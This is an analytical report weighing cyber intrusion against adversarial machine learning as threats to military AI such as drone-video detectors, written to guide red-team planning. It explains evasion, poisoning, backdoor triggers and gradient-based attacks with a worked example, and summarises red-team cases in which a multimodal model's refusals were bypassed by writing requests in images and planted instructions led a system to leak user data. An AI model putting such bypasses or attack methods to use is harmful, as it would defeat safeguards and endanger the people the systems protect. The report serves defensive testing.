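# Cyber intrusion and adversarial machine learning as threats to defense AI: which weighs more, and how red teams should divide their effort

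## Two kinds of attack and the choice a test planner makes

Armed forces use machine learning to search imagery, sort signals and propose targets. An enemy can attack this software in two broad ways. The first is intrusion, which means entering computers, accounts, networks or suppliers without authorization, by the same means that hackers use against a bank or a hospital. The second is to exploit how a model learns or decides. The study of these attacks and the defenses against them is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, makes much the same distinction. It catalogues attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to ordinary cybersecurity.

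The two kinds of attack call for different testers. Someone who is good at getting through a firewall usually can't explain why a model mistakes a truck for a shed, and the reverse is just as common. So a planner with a fixed number of hours to test the security of a military AI system has to decide which threat outweighs the other. Many practitioners answer with the slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients. Judging whether the slogan holds for military systems requires knowing what a gradient is, what an attacker needs to use one, and what "outweighs" means.

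### A tool that searches drone video

One example of defense AI is a tool that looks for vehicles in drone video. A drone films a road and sends the video by radio to a ground station. Software there splits the video into frames and passes each one to an image-recognition model. When the model finds a vehicle, the software draws a box around it and alerts an analyst, who decides whether the vehicle is real and whether it matters. In the pipeline that produces and maintains the model, people collect old footage, label the vehicles in it, train the model, store it as a file, install it, and later update it with newer footage.

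The Pentagon already uses such tools. In its Maven Smart System, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, vision models mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video with a yellow box, and human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. The military originally wanted AI because it had too few analysts to watch all the video. Before AI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported, a team of analysts working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of one drone's sensor data. If nobody has time to watch the whole video, analysts will probably not see a vehicle that the model misses.

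The model is a small part of what this report calls an AI-enabled system, a military system in which a trained model is one component among sensors, networks, software and people. An attacker can reach the drone-video tool in at least eight places.

| Place | What an attacker could do there | Does it take a break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Paint, cover or move a vehicle, or put out a dummy | No |
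| Sensor | Dazzle the camera, or tamper with it before delivery | Only for tampering |
| Data link | Jam the radio signal, or substitute false video | Not for jamming |
| Stored data | Alter archived footage or its labels | Usually, unless the program takes in outside footage that the attacker has seeded |
| Training | Change the training code or settings | Yes |
| Model file | Copy it, alter it or replace it | Yes |
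| Software | Use a flaw in a library to suppress alerts | Yes |
| User account | Log in as the analyst and read, dismiss or invent alerts | Yes, though a stolen password may be enough |

Most of the attacks in the table require entry of some kind, which is a first reason to take intrusion seriously. But the enemy already controls the scene and can alter it without breaking into any system. Crude methods also have a documented effect on the data link. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio caused critical mission disruptions during fiscal year 2023.

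### Four things to do to a model

In an evasion attack, the attacker causes a deployed model to make an error by changing its input, without altering the model itself. For example, the attacker might paint a truck with a pattern that keeps an object detector from finding it.

Poisoning means altering the training data so that the model misbehaves. An attacker who relabels a few thousand trucks as sheds makes the tool less accurate overall, and Vassilev and colleagues note in their taxonomy that developers can usually detect such broad damage by watching ordinary accuracy figures. Poisoning aimed at a handful of chosen cases barely changes those figures, and Vassilev and colleagues describe it as notoriously hard to defend against.

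A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known demonstration in which a model read stop signs correctly but reported a speed limit sign when a yellow square was added. For the drone tool, the trigger might be an orange panel on a truck's roof. An acceptance test would miss the backdoor unless one of the test images happened to contain the panel. However, the attacker has to tamper with the training data or training code and also get someone to mount the panel in the field.

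Model theft, which the literature calls model extraction, means obtaining a working copy of a model or its parameters. Researchers do it by sending the model many queries and recording the answers, while an intruder can copy the file directly. Either way, the thief can then practice attacks on the copy.

All four depend heavily on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can usually submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumptions very strong and say researchers adopt them mainly to test a system against the worst case. They describe black-box attacks as the most practical and report that recent techniques typically need fewer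 than 1,000 queries.

That second judgment fits a commercial service on the open internet better than it fits the drone tool. A truck driver on the road below doesn't see the tool's labels or confidence scores. Without a spy or an intrusion, the enemy can only train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the real one. It sometimes does, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

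### What a gradient is

A computed attack is an input that someone finds by optimization against a model, using either its gradients or repeated queries, so that the model errs. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It fits on one line:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered image. L is the loss, a number that is small when the model's answer is right and grows as the answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The step size ε (epsilon) is the most that any pixel may change. Developers use gradients during training to adjust the model's weights and lower the loss,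 whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the pixels and raise the loss.

Suppose the drone tool processed only three pixels, with values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It computes a score as 2 times the first, minus 3 times the second, plus the third, and reports a vehicle whenever the score is above zero. The score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the analyst gets an alert. There really is a vehicle, so the loss rises as the score falls. Darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second lowers the score, which means the signs of the loss gradient are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the new pixels are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the new score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the analyst gets no alert. Of the eight ways to push the three pixels up or down by 0.1 each, only this one flips the answer, which is why random noise makes a poor attack.

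Someone might still notice changes of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues' main argument was that real images are easier to attack because they have so many pixels. In a model that adds up weighted pixels, the score moves by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels, which in the toy case is 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6. With 300 pixels of the same average weight, changing each pixel by 0.001, too little to notice, would move the score just as far.

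For a model as simple as the toy, the formula gives the most damaging change possible within the step limit. For a deep network it gives only an approximation, but one good enough to do harm. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network on the full set of digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The best-known picture from this work, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, shows a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change no viewer would notice. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method's inventors designed it for speed rather than to find the smallest possible change; attacks that take several smaller steps do better.

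These figures all come from digital images, where the attacker can both read the model's weights and set each pixel directly. An enemy on the road can do neither. Only field trials can show whether a printed pattern still works despite distance, dust and a moving camera.

### The deception that needs no mathematics

Before D-Day the Allies parked inflatable tanks across the Channel from Pas de Calais, and German analysts took the tanks in Luftwaffe photographs for an army preparing to land there. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* uses the story as an analogy for attacks on pattern-matching software, but the story can also serve as a literal example of simple deception, which a test should cover. Simple deception means fooling a model by guesswork, trial and error or knowledge of the field, without breaking into a system or computing an attack. The attacker might use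 decoys, camouflage or, against a chatbot, plainly worded prompts.

Vassilev and colleagues also describe a civilian case. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licenses past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. They correctly list the case under evasion, because the term refers to the effect on the model, whatever the method. A count of "evasion attacks" can therefore include both simple disguises and attacks computed using gradients, so the total is not reliable evidence about computed attacks.

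Dividing attacks into cyber intrusion and adversarial machine learning leaves out simple physical deception, such as an inflatable tank. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) considered unsophisticated attacks a larger danger than computed ones, judging them more probable and just as hard to defend against. They had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, but these were one organization's commercial systems, so the findings apply to a battlefield only by analogy, although armies have long hidden vehicles. It can also be hard to tell an attack from ordinary behavior, such as wearing sunglasses near a face-recognition camera, as Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report from an expert workshop. A truck under a camouflage net raises the same difficulty,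 because its crew may never have heard of the model.

### When a break-in delivers the model attack

Intrusion describes how an attacker gains access, while evasion, poisoning and backdoors describe what happens to the model, so a single operation can include both. For example, an intruder copies the drone tool's model file, a laboratory in the attacker's country uses full white-box knowledge of the model to compute a pattern that fools it, and a crew paints the pattern on a truck. The theft appears in the network logs, but the analyst simply receives no alert. Whoever writes the incident report will call the operation an intrusion or an evasion depending on which part they saw.

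Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, go further. An intruder can reach the same goals as a computed attack without any optimization, for instance by altering the model's stored numbers directly, and they consider this route often more practical, "assuming cyber access". Once the attacker is inside, changing a file is surely easier than designing a pattern of paint, but the comparison should also include the difficulty of getting inside a classified military network.

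The two kinds of weakness also differ in what a program can do once a tester finds them. An administrator can close an open port the same day. Musser and colleagues warn that repairing a model may require expensive retraining, may lower its performance on non-adversarial inputs, and may not be possible at all. The program might then field the tool with a known weakness and add other safeguards, which take time to arrange.

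### Red teams and their hours

A red team attacks its own side's system, with permission, as a real adversary would, so that the owners learn where it is vulnerable and the defenders get practice. DOT&E relies on the military services' cyber red teams for exercises and operational tests, which try out a system under realistic conditions with its intended users.

Red teams have long been scarce. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal year 2017 described a continuing shortage of certified teams that could portray realistic threats. After the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers reached many networks through one supplier's software, the office described the teams as "stretched thin by high demand", and it asked for more of them again in its account of fiscal year 2023. AI adds to their workload, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation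 of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively, so a team can test only a sample.

Oversight has shrunk in the meantime. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to drop functions that no statute requires and to cut its civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 173 weapons programs on its oversight list that month and later removed 90, some because they had merged or ended. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the office closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, while a new cyber unit filled its posts faster than most of the rest of the office. These changes affect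 the overseers and not the red teams, but a planner who wants hours for testing the model may now find less support in that office than one who wants them for testing the network.

### Three meanings of "outweighs"

People who argue that intrusion outweighs adversarial machine learning, or the other way round, often mean different things.

They may mean that it happens more often, which can be counted, at least where victims notice and report it. They may mean that it takes the attacker less effort. Security engineers call the effort needed to succeed the work factor, and Evtimov and colleagues recommend weighing it against what the attacker stands to gain. Or they may mean that it does more damage to the mission. For the drone tool, damage could be a missed column of armor or a flood of false alerts. The Belfer Center lists loss of faith among an attacker's possible aims, and an analyst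 who loses faith in the tool and switches it off gives the enemy most of what a successful evasion would.

The three can rank the threats differently. Suppose that in one year ten intruders each steal an analyst's password and read a day of alerts, while a single backdoor hides a brigade on the morning the brigade attacks. Intrusion ranks higher on frequency, by ten to one, and very likely on cost, but no commander would say that it mattered more.

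Vassilev and colleagues treat risk as a combination of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be, so frequency alone can't settle which threat weighs more. Frequency is also the measure most likely to mislead a military planner. Criminals who want money attack every week and leave a long record, but a state that has found a way to blind an enemy's drones has good reason to save it for the first day of a war, so no uses of it will be recorded before then.

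## Reading the record of real attacks

The slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients came out of a week-long seminar on machine learning security at Dagstuhl, Germany, in July 2022. The opening talk presented a survey in which people who build machine learning systems, when asked about securing them, replied "Why do so?" During the week, attendees from industry kept saying that real attackers guess. Two academics decided to check this with co-authors at Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports their findings.

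People still rely on that work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, credits Apruzzese with the observation that no concrete evidence shows a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. Microsoft's AI red team also cites him. Much of the slogan therefore traces back to one group, though it can sound like the conclusion of many independent observers, so it matters what that group examined.

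### Nine thousand doubtful web pages

Apruzzese and colleagues started by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, for incidents that stemmed from computed inputs. They found none. The database is well suited to studying how the deployment of AI leads to harm, as Hoffmann does in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, and its entries range from car accidents to discriminatory algorithms. But it was never a promising place to look for attacks, because the entries depend on published reports, and no report appears if nobody notices an attack or the victim keeps quiet about it.

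They then turned to attacks that had not yet become news. A well-known cybersecurity company gave them data from its phishing detector. A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or shop to steal passwords, and the detector uses deep learning to recognize the imitation. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the first study, describes how a commercial detector of this kind works. The model compares a web page with the pages of known brands and computes a confidence score for whether it imitates one of them. The system treats the page as phishing if the score is high and lets it through as harmless if the score is low. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts to judge.

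In July 2022 the detector returned uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, the great majority because they were out of distribution, meaning that they resembled nothing in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attributed most of the detector's failures to natural changes that no developer could have predicted. They examined a small subset of the remaining pages by hand and have since released screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

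The tricks on these pages were decades old, and anyone with an image editor could have used them. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of a case record from the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, gives counts for what is almost certainly the same sample. It lists eleven tricks, the same number that Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* gives in announcing a talk by two of the paper's authors. The phishers changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23, cropped it in 20, left out the company's name in 16 and left out the logo in 13. The rarest trick, masking, appeared three times. The counts add up to 147, so if they refer to the 100 published pages, a typical page combined one or two tricks.

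Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence in any of this that attackers had computed gradients. They described the finding with the legal term *probatio diabolica*, a proof that nobody could reasonably be asked to supply. They end their poster by conceding that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)!"

The company's sampling method is another reason for caution, because the pages came from the middle of the model's confidence range. An attacker who optimizes a page against the model tries to lower that confidence, and a page that scores low enough passes as harmless without an analyst seeing it. The queue will therefore tend to collect partly successful attacks, and the best computed ones would be missing. However, I don't think this invalidates the evidence.

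A phisher working against a substitute model can't see where the real thresholds lie, so some of his pages would fall between them by accident. If computed attacks were common, a few should have turned up in the queue.

In a later, much larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 451,514 real phishing pages between July 2021 and July 2023 and ran them through detectors from the research literature. For each of six detectors, they individually examined a sample of 1,000 pages it had missed. Four of the detectors work mainly by recognizing logos. Of the sampled pages these four missed, 35% to 76%, depending on the detector, had a plainly visible change, such as a recolored or missing logo.

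That total may slightly overstate how often phishers evade detection on purpose, because it includes outdated logos, which made up 19% of the misses by a detector named Phishpedia. A phisher who uses an old logo may be careless.

The remaining pages are harder to interpret because their logos looked close to the genuine ones, yet the models failed to match them. Ji and colleagues analyzed 206 such pages that Phishpedia missed, and 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and 0.83, the threshold for a match. They suggest that some phishers may be adjusting logos to stay under the threshold. The evidence for this is weak, because every missed page in this group scores below the threshold by definition, the range is wide, and phishers had little reason to tune their pages to research models that protected few real users. But the reviewers also sorted pages by eye, and a well-made computed change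 is hard to see. For roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the misses, depending on the detector, the reviewers could not tell from looking at the page how the phisher had made it.

Ji and colleagues also altered logos themselves, put them on pages with look-alike web addresses, and counted how many of the pages Phishpedia caught. It caught 68% with the original logos and 59% with computed changes, including some made with the fast gradient sign method. It caught 53% with visible changes of the kind phishers already use, and 11% with the logo deleted. These results help explain why a phisher might not bother with optimization.

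### Four layers at Facebook

A second case in Apruzzese and colleagues is Facebook's four-layer anti-spam system. The outer layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Every layer uses machine learning alongside other techniques, and deep learning is most effective in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and delays its response, so a spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer caught it or whether a model was involved.

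Most academic attacks leave all of this out. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 of which considered only deep learning. A method that defeats a deep network in the laboratory would not help a spammer whose account an outer layer had already blocked.

The lack of feedback certainly carries over to the drone-video tool from the first section, but the outer layers carry over badly. The camera films whatever is in front of it and the software passes the frames to the model, with no equivalent of a blocked account or a limit on queries. A military system may well have other checks, such as a radar that covers the same road, but a planner has to find out whether they exist and can't assume they do because Facebook has outer layers.

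### What practitioners report

The people who build these systems are another source of evidence, although they don't always distinguish model attacks from intrusion the way researchers do. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Some moved from evasion to cryptographic keys within a single sentence. Most lacked an adequate understanding of how to secure a machine-learning system in production, and more than a third felt insecure about the subject. If a company like this reports that it has never suffered an attack on its model, its staff may simply not know what to look for. The interviews did provide evidence of semi-automated fraud against working systems.

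In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) report a larger survey of 271 practitioners, 201 of whom answered all 43 questions. They compared the access that attacks in the academic literature require with the access outsiders have in practice. Companies tended either to let people query a model and see its outputs or to give no access at all. Papers on poisoning often let the attacker alter an unrealistically large part of the training data, and papers on black-box evasion and model theft often allowed too many queries.

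This supports the slogan only in part. All six kinds of attack in the survey remained possible at some companies, and the literature contains versions that need less data or fewer queries. An earlier survey by members of the same group had also recorded cases of poisoning and evasion in the wild, though these may not have involved any computation. The questions concerned the access that companies grant. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be larger, and it plainly is larger once somebody breaks in and copies the model. A military program that lets no outsider query its model has closed the public route, but what an attacker can reach then depends on how secure its network is.

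The closest thing to a count of causes is a database of 32 AI security incidents, which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compiled from earlier and new reports in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*. Many of the incidents happened because an organization had neglected ordinary security and privacy practices, which favors the practitioners' view. But the database covers only incidents that came to light, which are not a representative sample, and the published accounts left out too much about the companies and their systems for the attackers' motives to be properly investigated.

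*Position* (2024), which proposes a standard way of reporting AI security incidents, says they "seem not to occur widely". It cites Grosse's work for this, so it is not a second, independent observation. The reports it mentions are varied and include malicious software dependencies, bypassed malware detectors and manipulated search results. None of these studies counts both break-ins and model attacks across the same set of systems, so a planner cannot use them to work out how many intrusions occur for every computed attack.

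### Microsoft's own attackers

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's AI red team learned from more than 80 operations, which had covered over 100 products by October 2024. One of its eight lessons is that you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. The gradient-based attacks took a lot of computation and usually required full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give.

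In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts both pictures and text. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers typed the request, but it often complied when they wrote the same kind of request across an image. In another operation, the testers attacked a whole system with prompts they wrote by hand. They used prompts in less common languages to discover the names of internal functions, planted an instruction that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data.

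The weakness can also be in software outside the model. One product processed uploaded videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video tool. That version had a known type of flaw that let an attacker use a specially made video file to make the server send requests into the company's internal network. A tester who tested only the model would have missed it. The drone tool also has to decode video, and an outdated decoder would be just as risky there.

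These results come from testers, who were free to choose their methods. They are good evidence of what succeeds against commercial generative AI, but weaker evidence of what hostile attackers choose. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend simple techniques because real adversaries are more likely to try them, a judgment they base on Apruzzese's phishing pages as well as their own experience. Strangers can also reach these products far more easily than they can reach the drone tool.

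### Soldiers' tablets in Ukraine

The best-documented attacks by a state at war involve ordinary military software. In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had stopped Russian military intelligence from getting into a system the Ukrainian armed forces use to share combat information. According to the SBU, the Russians had captured Android tablets on the battlefield, studied them, and planned to use their access to spread malware to other devices.

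Later that month the cyber agencies of Britain, the United States and their allies published an analysis of the malware, which they named Infamous Chisel. It periodically searched an infected device for files of interest, including those of military applications, and sent them to the attackers. It also gave the attackers continued access to the device. The agencies judged its components to be of low to medium sophistication and noted that its makers had done little to hide it.

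A capable state with a great deal at stake simply picked up a device that already had access and used it. This is good evidence that armies face intrusion, and that petty criminals aren't the only ones who work this way. It is of limited use for comparing the two threats, because the malware stole information and the agencies' analysis describes no attempt to fool or alter a model. Someone who wants the enemy's plans has no use for an attack computed to fool one, so the case doesn't show which method a state would choose to blind an image-recognition model.

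### How an attack on a model stays out of the record

Intruders leave traces such as log entries, unfamiliar files and logins at odd hours, and a whole industry looks for them. Many countries also require companies to report certain data breaches. When an attacker successfully evades a model, the analyst sees no alert, and hardly any organization has to report that its model made a mistake.

Suppose the drone tool misses one truck in ten on an ordinary day, because of dust, shadow or a bad angle. If 200 trucks pass, it misses about 20, and chance alone will move that figure up or down by about four. If the enemy hides three more trucks with a computed pattern, the tool misses about 23, which is within that normal variation. Even someone who rewatched all the video and counted every truck would have no statistical reason to suspect an attack.

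Grosse and colleagues thought the problem of unnoticed attacks serious enough to ask their respondents how likely they would be to notice one. The problem is worse with subtler methods, because a small computed change may be invisible or look like a camera fault, whereas a wig or a missing logo is recognizable as a trick once somebody looks.

However, widespread use of computed patterns to fool drones would be unlikely to stay hidden for long. The pattern has to be on the vehicle, and known patterns of this sort tend to look odd at close range. Armies also photograph the vehicles they capture. If one side had painted these patterns on hundreds of vehicles, the other would probably have captured some by now. This argument doesn't rule out a pattern used on four vehicles for one operation.

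Secrecy is a weaker objection than people sometimes suppose, because it reduces reports of both intrusions and adversarial attacks. Companies are reluctant to talk. Two multinationals declined interviews with Bieringer and colleagues after internal risk assessments, and the company behind the pages in Draganovic and colleagues appears only as "Sigma". Armed forces disclose even less, but they classify a break-in at least as readily as a failure of their image recognition. Secrecy therefore doesn't by itself explain why adversarial attacks are the ones missing from the record. The difference in how easily victims notice the two kinds of attack could explain it.

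The remaining objection is that phishers differ from military attackers. A phisher sends out thousands of pages and needs only a few victims. If a page fails, he makes another, so he has little reason to spend a month optimizing one. A state preparing a single operation against one kind of drone can justify that month of work, and it may also have a laboratory and a stolen copy of the model.

Beating the model may also be worth more to an enemy facing the drone tool than to a phisher. Draganovic and colleagues describe phishing detection as a decision in two steps, first by the software and then by the user. They showed 126 people pages that had got past a commercial detector. Some pages fooled most of them, while others were easy to spot. A phisher who beats the model still has to fool the user, so he may lose victims if he uses crude tricks that people can see. An enemy who beats the drone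 tool's model may not have to fool a person as well.

A state therefore has more reason than a phisher to attack a model, but it wouldn't necessarily use gradient-based methods. Covering the target with a tarpaulin might work just as well, and judging by the phishing record, attackers who find an easy method tend to stay with it.

### What zero cases can prove

A little arithmetic shows how much an empty record is worth. Suppose an investigator takes 300 real attacks on AI systems, chosen at random, and finds that none of them was computed. Let p be the true share of computed attacks. The chance that one attack, drawn at random, is not computed is 1 − p, and the chance that all 300 are not is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the largest p that the result still leaves reasonably open, set that chance at 5%:

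(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With 95% confidence, then, computed attacks make up at most about 1% of the total. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, finding zero cases in n gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n.

The calculation assumes that the investigator recognizes every computed attack. If the investigator recognizes only a share r of them, the chance that a random attack is identified as computed falls from p to p × r. The data limit only that product, so the limit on p becomes 0.0099/r. If r is 0.2, the limit rises to about 5%. The table gives limits for other values of r and for a sample of 100, the number of phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues released.

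| Computed attacks the investigator would recognize | Upper limit on their share after 0 in 300 | Upper limit after 0 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 3% |
| One in two | 2% | 6% |
| One in five | 5% | 15% |
| One in twenty | 20% | 59% |
| One in a hundred | 99% | No limit |

The slogan holds up well even if investigators overlook four computed attacks out of five, because such attacks would still be a small minority. The record becomes worthless only if investigators miss nearly all of them. That seems unlikely for phishing pages, which analysts can study on a screen at leisure, but much more likely for a truck that a drone filmed once from three kilometres away.

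A company could measure r instead of guessing it by slipping a few dozen computed pages into its analysts' queue and counting how many they identify correctly. A military program could do the same with archived video. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples, which would raise r as well as measure it.

Even with a better value of r, the limit would apply only to the population from which the investigator drew the cases. The 100 phishing pages came from the doubtful part of one company's traffic, so they set no limit on what an army would do to another army's drones. Setting one would require a collection of attacks on fielded military models, and no such collection is public. With n at zero, (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 for every p, so the formula rules out no value of p.

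## Checking whether computed attacks work in the field

There is no public collection of attacks on fielded military models, so the next best evidence comes from researchers who built such attacks and tested them. The main military example is a December 2022 study by RAND, a nonprofit American research organization. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies. The models they used are now old and newer tests exist, but people still rely on the conclusion.

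In the scenario, the American side searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. An AI model processes each sensor's output, another system combines the results, and people review whatever it flags. The enemy wants the asset to go unnoticed.

Zhang and colleagues left out decoys, which cause false alerts, because they lacked time and resources and their sponsor preferred it. They also left out pixels altered inside the American network, because an intruder there could do worse. Their conclusion therefore covers only an enemy outside the network who hides things, and a tester also has to consider other threats.

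### What the attacker's knowledge is worth

The first experiment took place entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cars, ships and dogs. The network classified 73% of them correctly. The researchers then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, described in the first section, at five levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker without access to the model had to work from a substitute.

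| What the attacker knows | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, and the model did little better than that even against the ignorant attacker. An attacker who stole everything did only ten points better than the ignorant one. This result fits poorly with the report's main claim that such attacks are hard because they require a lot of knowledge.

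Zhang and colleagues say the hard part is building the substitute, because a real enemy would have to collect and label his own images. This was easy in the experiment. They suspect that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that the substitute ended up very similar to the target. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the attack weakened only slightly, leaving 20% accuracy instead of 18%. But enemy drone footage could differ from American footage by much more than a blur. The simulated attacker could also change every pixel, which is impossible with paint. I think the experiment shows that keeping a model secret does not guarantee its safety, but not much more than that. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the department repeat it on production models.

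They also tried two defenses. The first was to split the training data three ways, train a model on each part, and switch to a spare if someone stole the one in use. Each spare was weaker because it had seen less data, with 10% to 12% accuracy under the black-box attack, against 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The second was to shuffle the pixels in a way the enemy could not easily copy. This made the attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 20%.

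### A Jeep in the desert

The field test used adversarial patches, which are printed patterns computed in advance to make a detector err when they appear in the scene. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with a few buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They used three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of all three.

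Digitally pasting the patches into images reduced detection to nearly zero for every model. On the real Jeep, the patches affected detection only below about 100 feet (30 meters). Above that altitude, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly.

The report illustrates this with sample frames and doesn't give a success rate for each height, so it is hard to say how well the patches worked even below 100 feet. In the frames from that height, the detectors detected the Jeep as two objects instead of one, which would still alert an analyst.

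The detectors were also poorly suited to the scene. None had a class for Jeeps, two were trained on satellite images of built-up areas, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. They still detected the Jeep in most of the unpatched frames, often enough for a meaningful comparison. Zhang and colleagues also report that they could not reproduce some published attacks, and they suspect that some results in the literature are cherry-picked.

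### Pixels matter more than altitude

The figure of 100 feet applies only to one camera and one set of patches, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it spans in the image. If each pixel shows g meters of ground, a patch s meters wide spans s/g pixels. Doubling the altitude doubles g and halves the number of pixels, but doubling the focal length cancels the change.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express the same limit from the printer's side:

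ρ = R·g/s

Here R is the number of printed elements across the patch, and ρ is how many of them fall within the width of one pixel. The decal was 2 meters wide with 256 elements across, and each pixel showed 5.6 centimeters of ground, so the decal spanned about 36 pixels and ρ was about 7.2. The camera averages the elements within each pixel into one color, so the model never receives any finer detail.

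Zhang and colleagues also claim that at real surveillance distances the enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields. Suppose a patch has to span 36 pixels. A football field is about 110 meters long, so each pixel would show about 3 meters of ground, and a Jeep would be little more than one pixel long. No detector would find the Jeep, even without a patch. If the camera is sharp enough to find a Jeep, a much smaller patch will span 36 pixels. A football field is a reasonable estimate of the patch size needed to hide a large fixed site in coarse imagery, but I don't think the estimate is much use for trucks.

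The detectors still recognized the Jeep when the camera could no longer make out the patch. This is the more durable result, and it favors the defender at any distance.

Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of height in a simulator, using decals on vehicle roofs. The target was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The attacker had full access to the model. With the camera looking almost straight down, the attack's success fell quickly.

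| Altitude | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Each row covers only 55 to 68 cases, and there were only three test vehicles, so the exact percentages mean little, but the trend agrees with RAND's. Success also varied with viewing angle. Across all altitudes, it fell from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

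Four ordinary object detectors, the kind a drone video tool would use, were harder to fool. A computed decal never beat a control decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points, even on the detector the attacker had optimized against. Between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from having any object on the truck's roof. A red team that reports a decal's success rate without testing a control decal of the same size may be measuring the effect of covering the truck.

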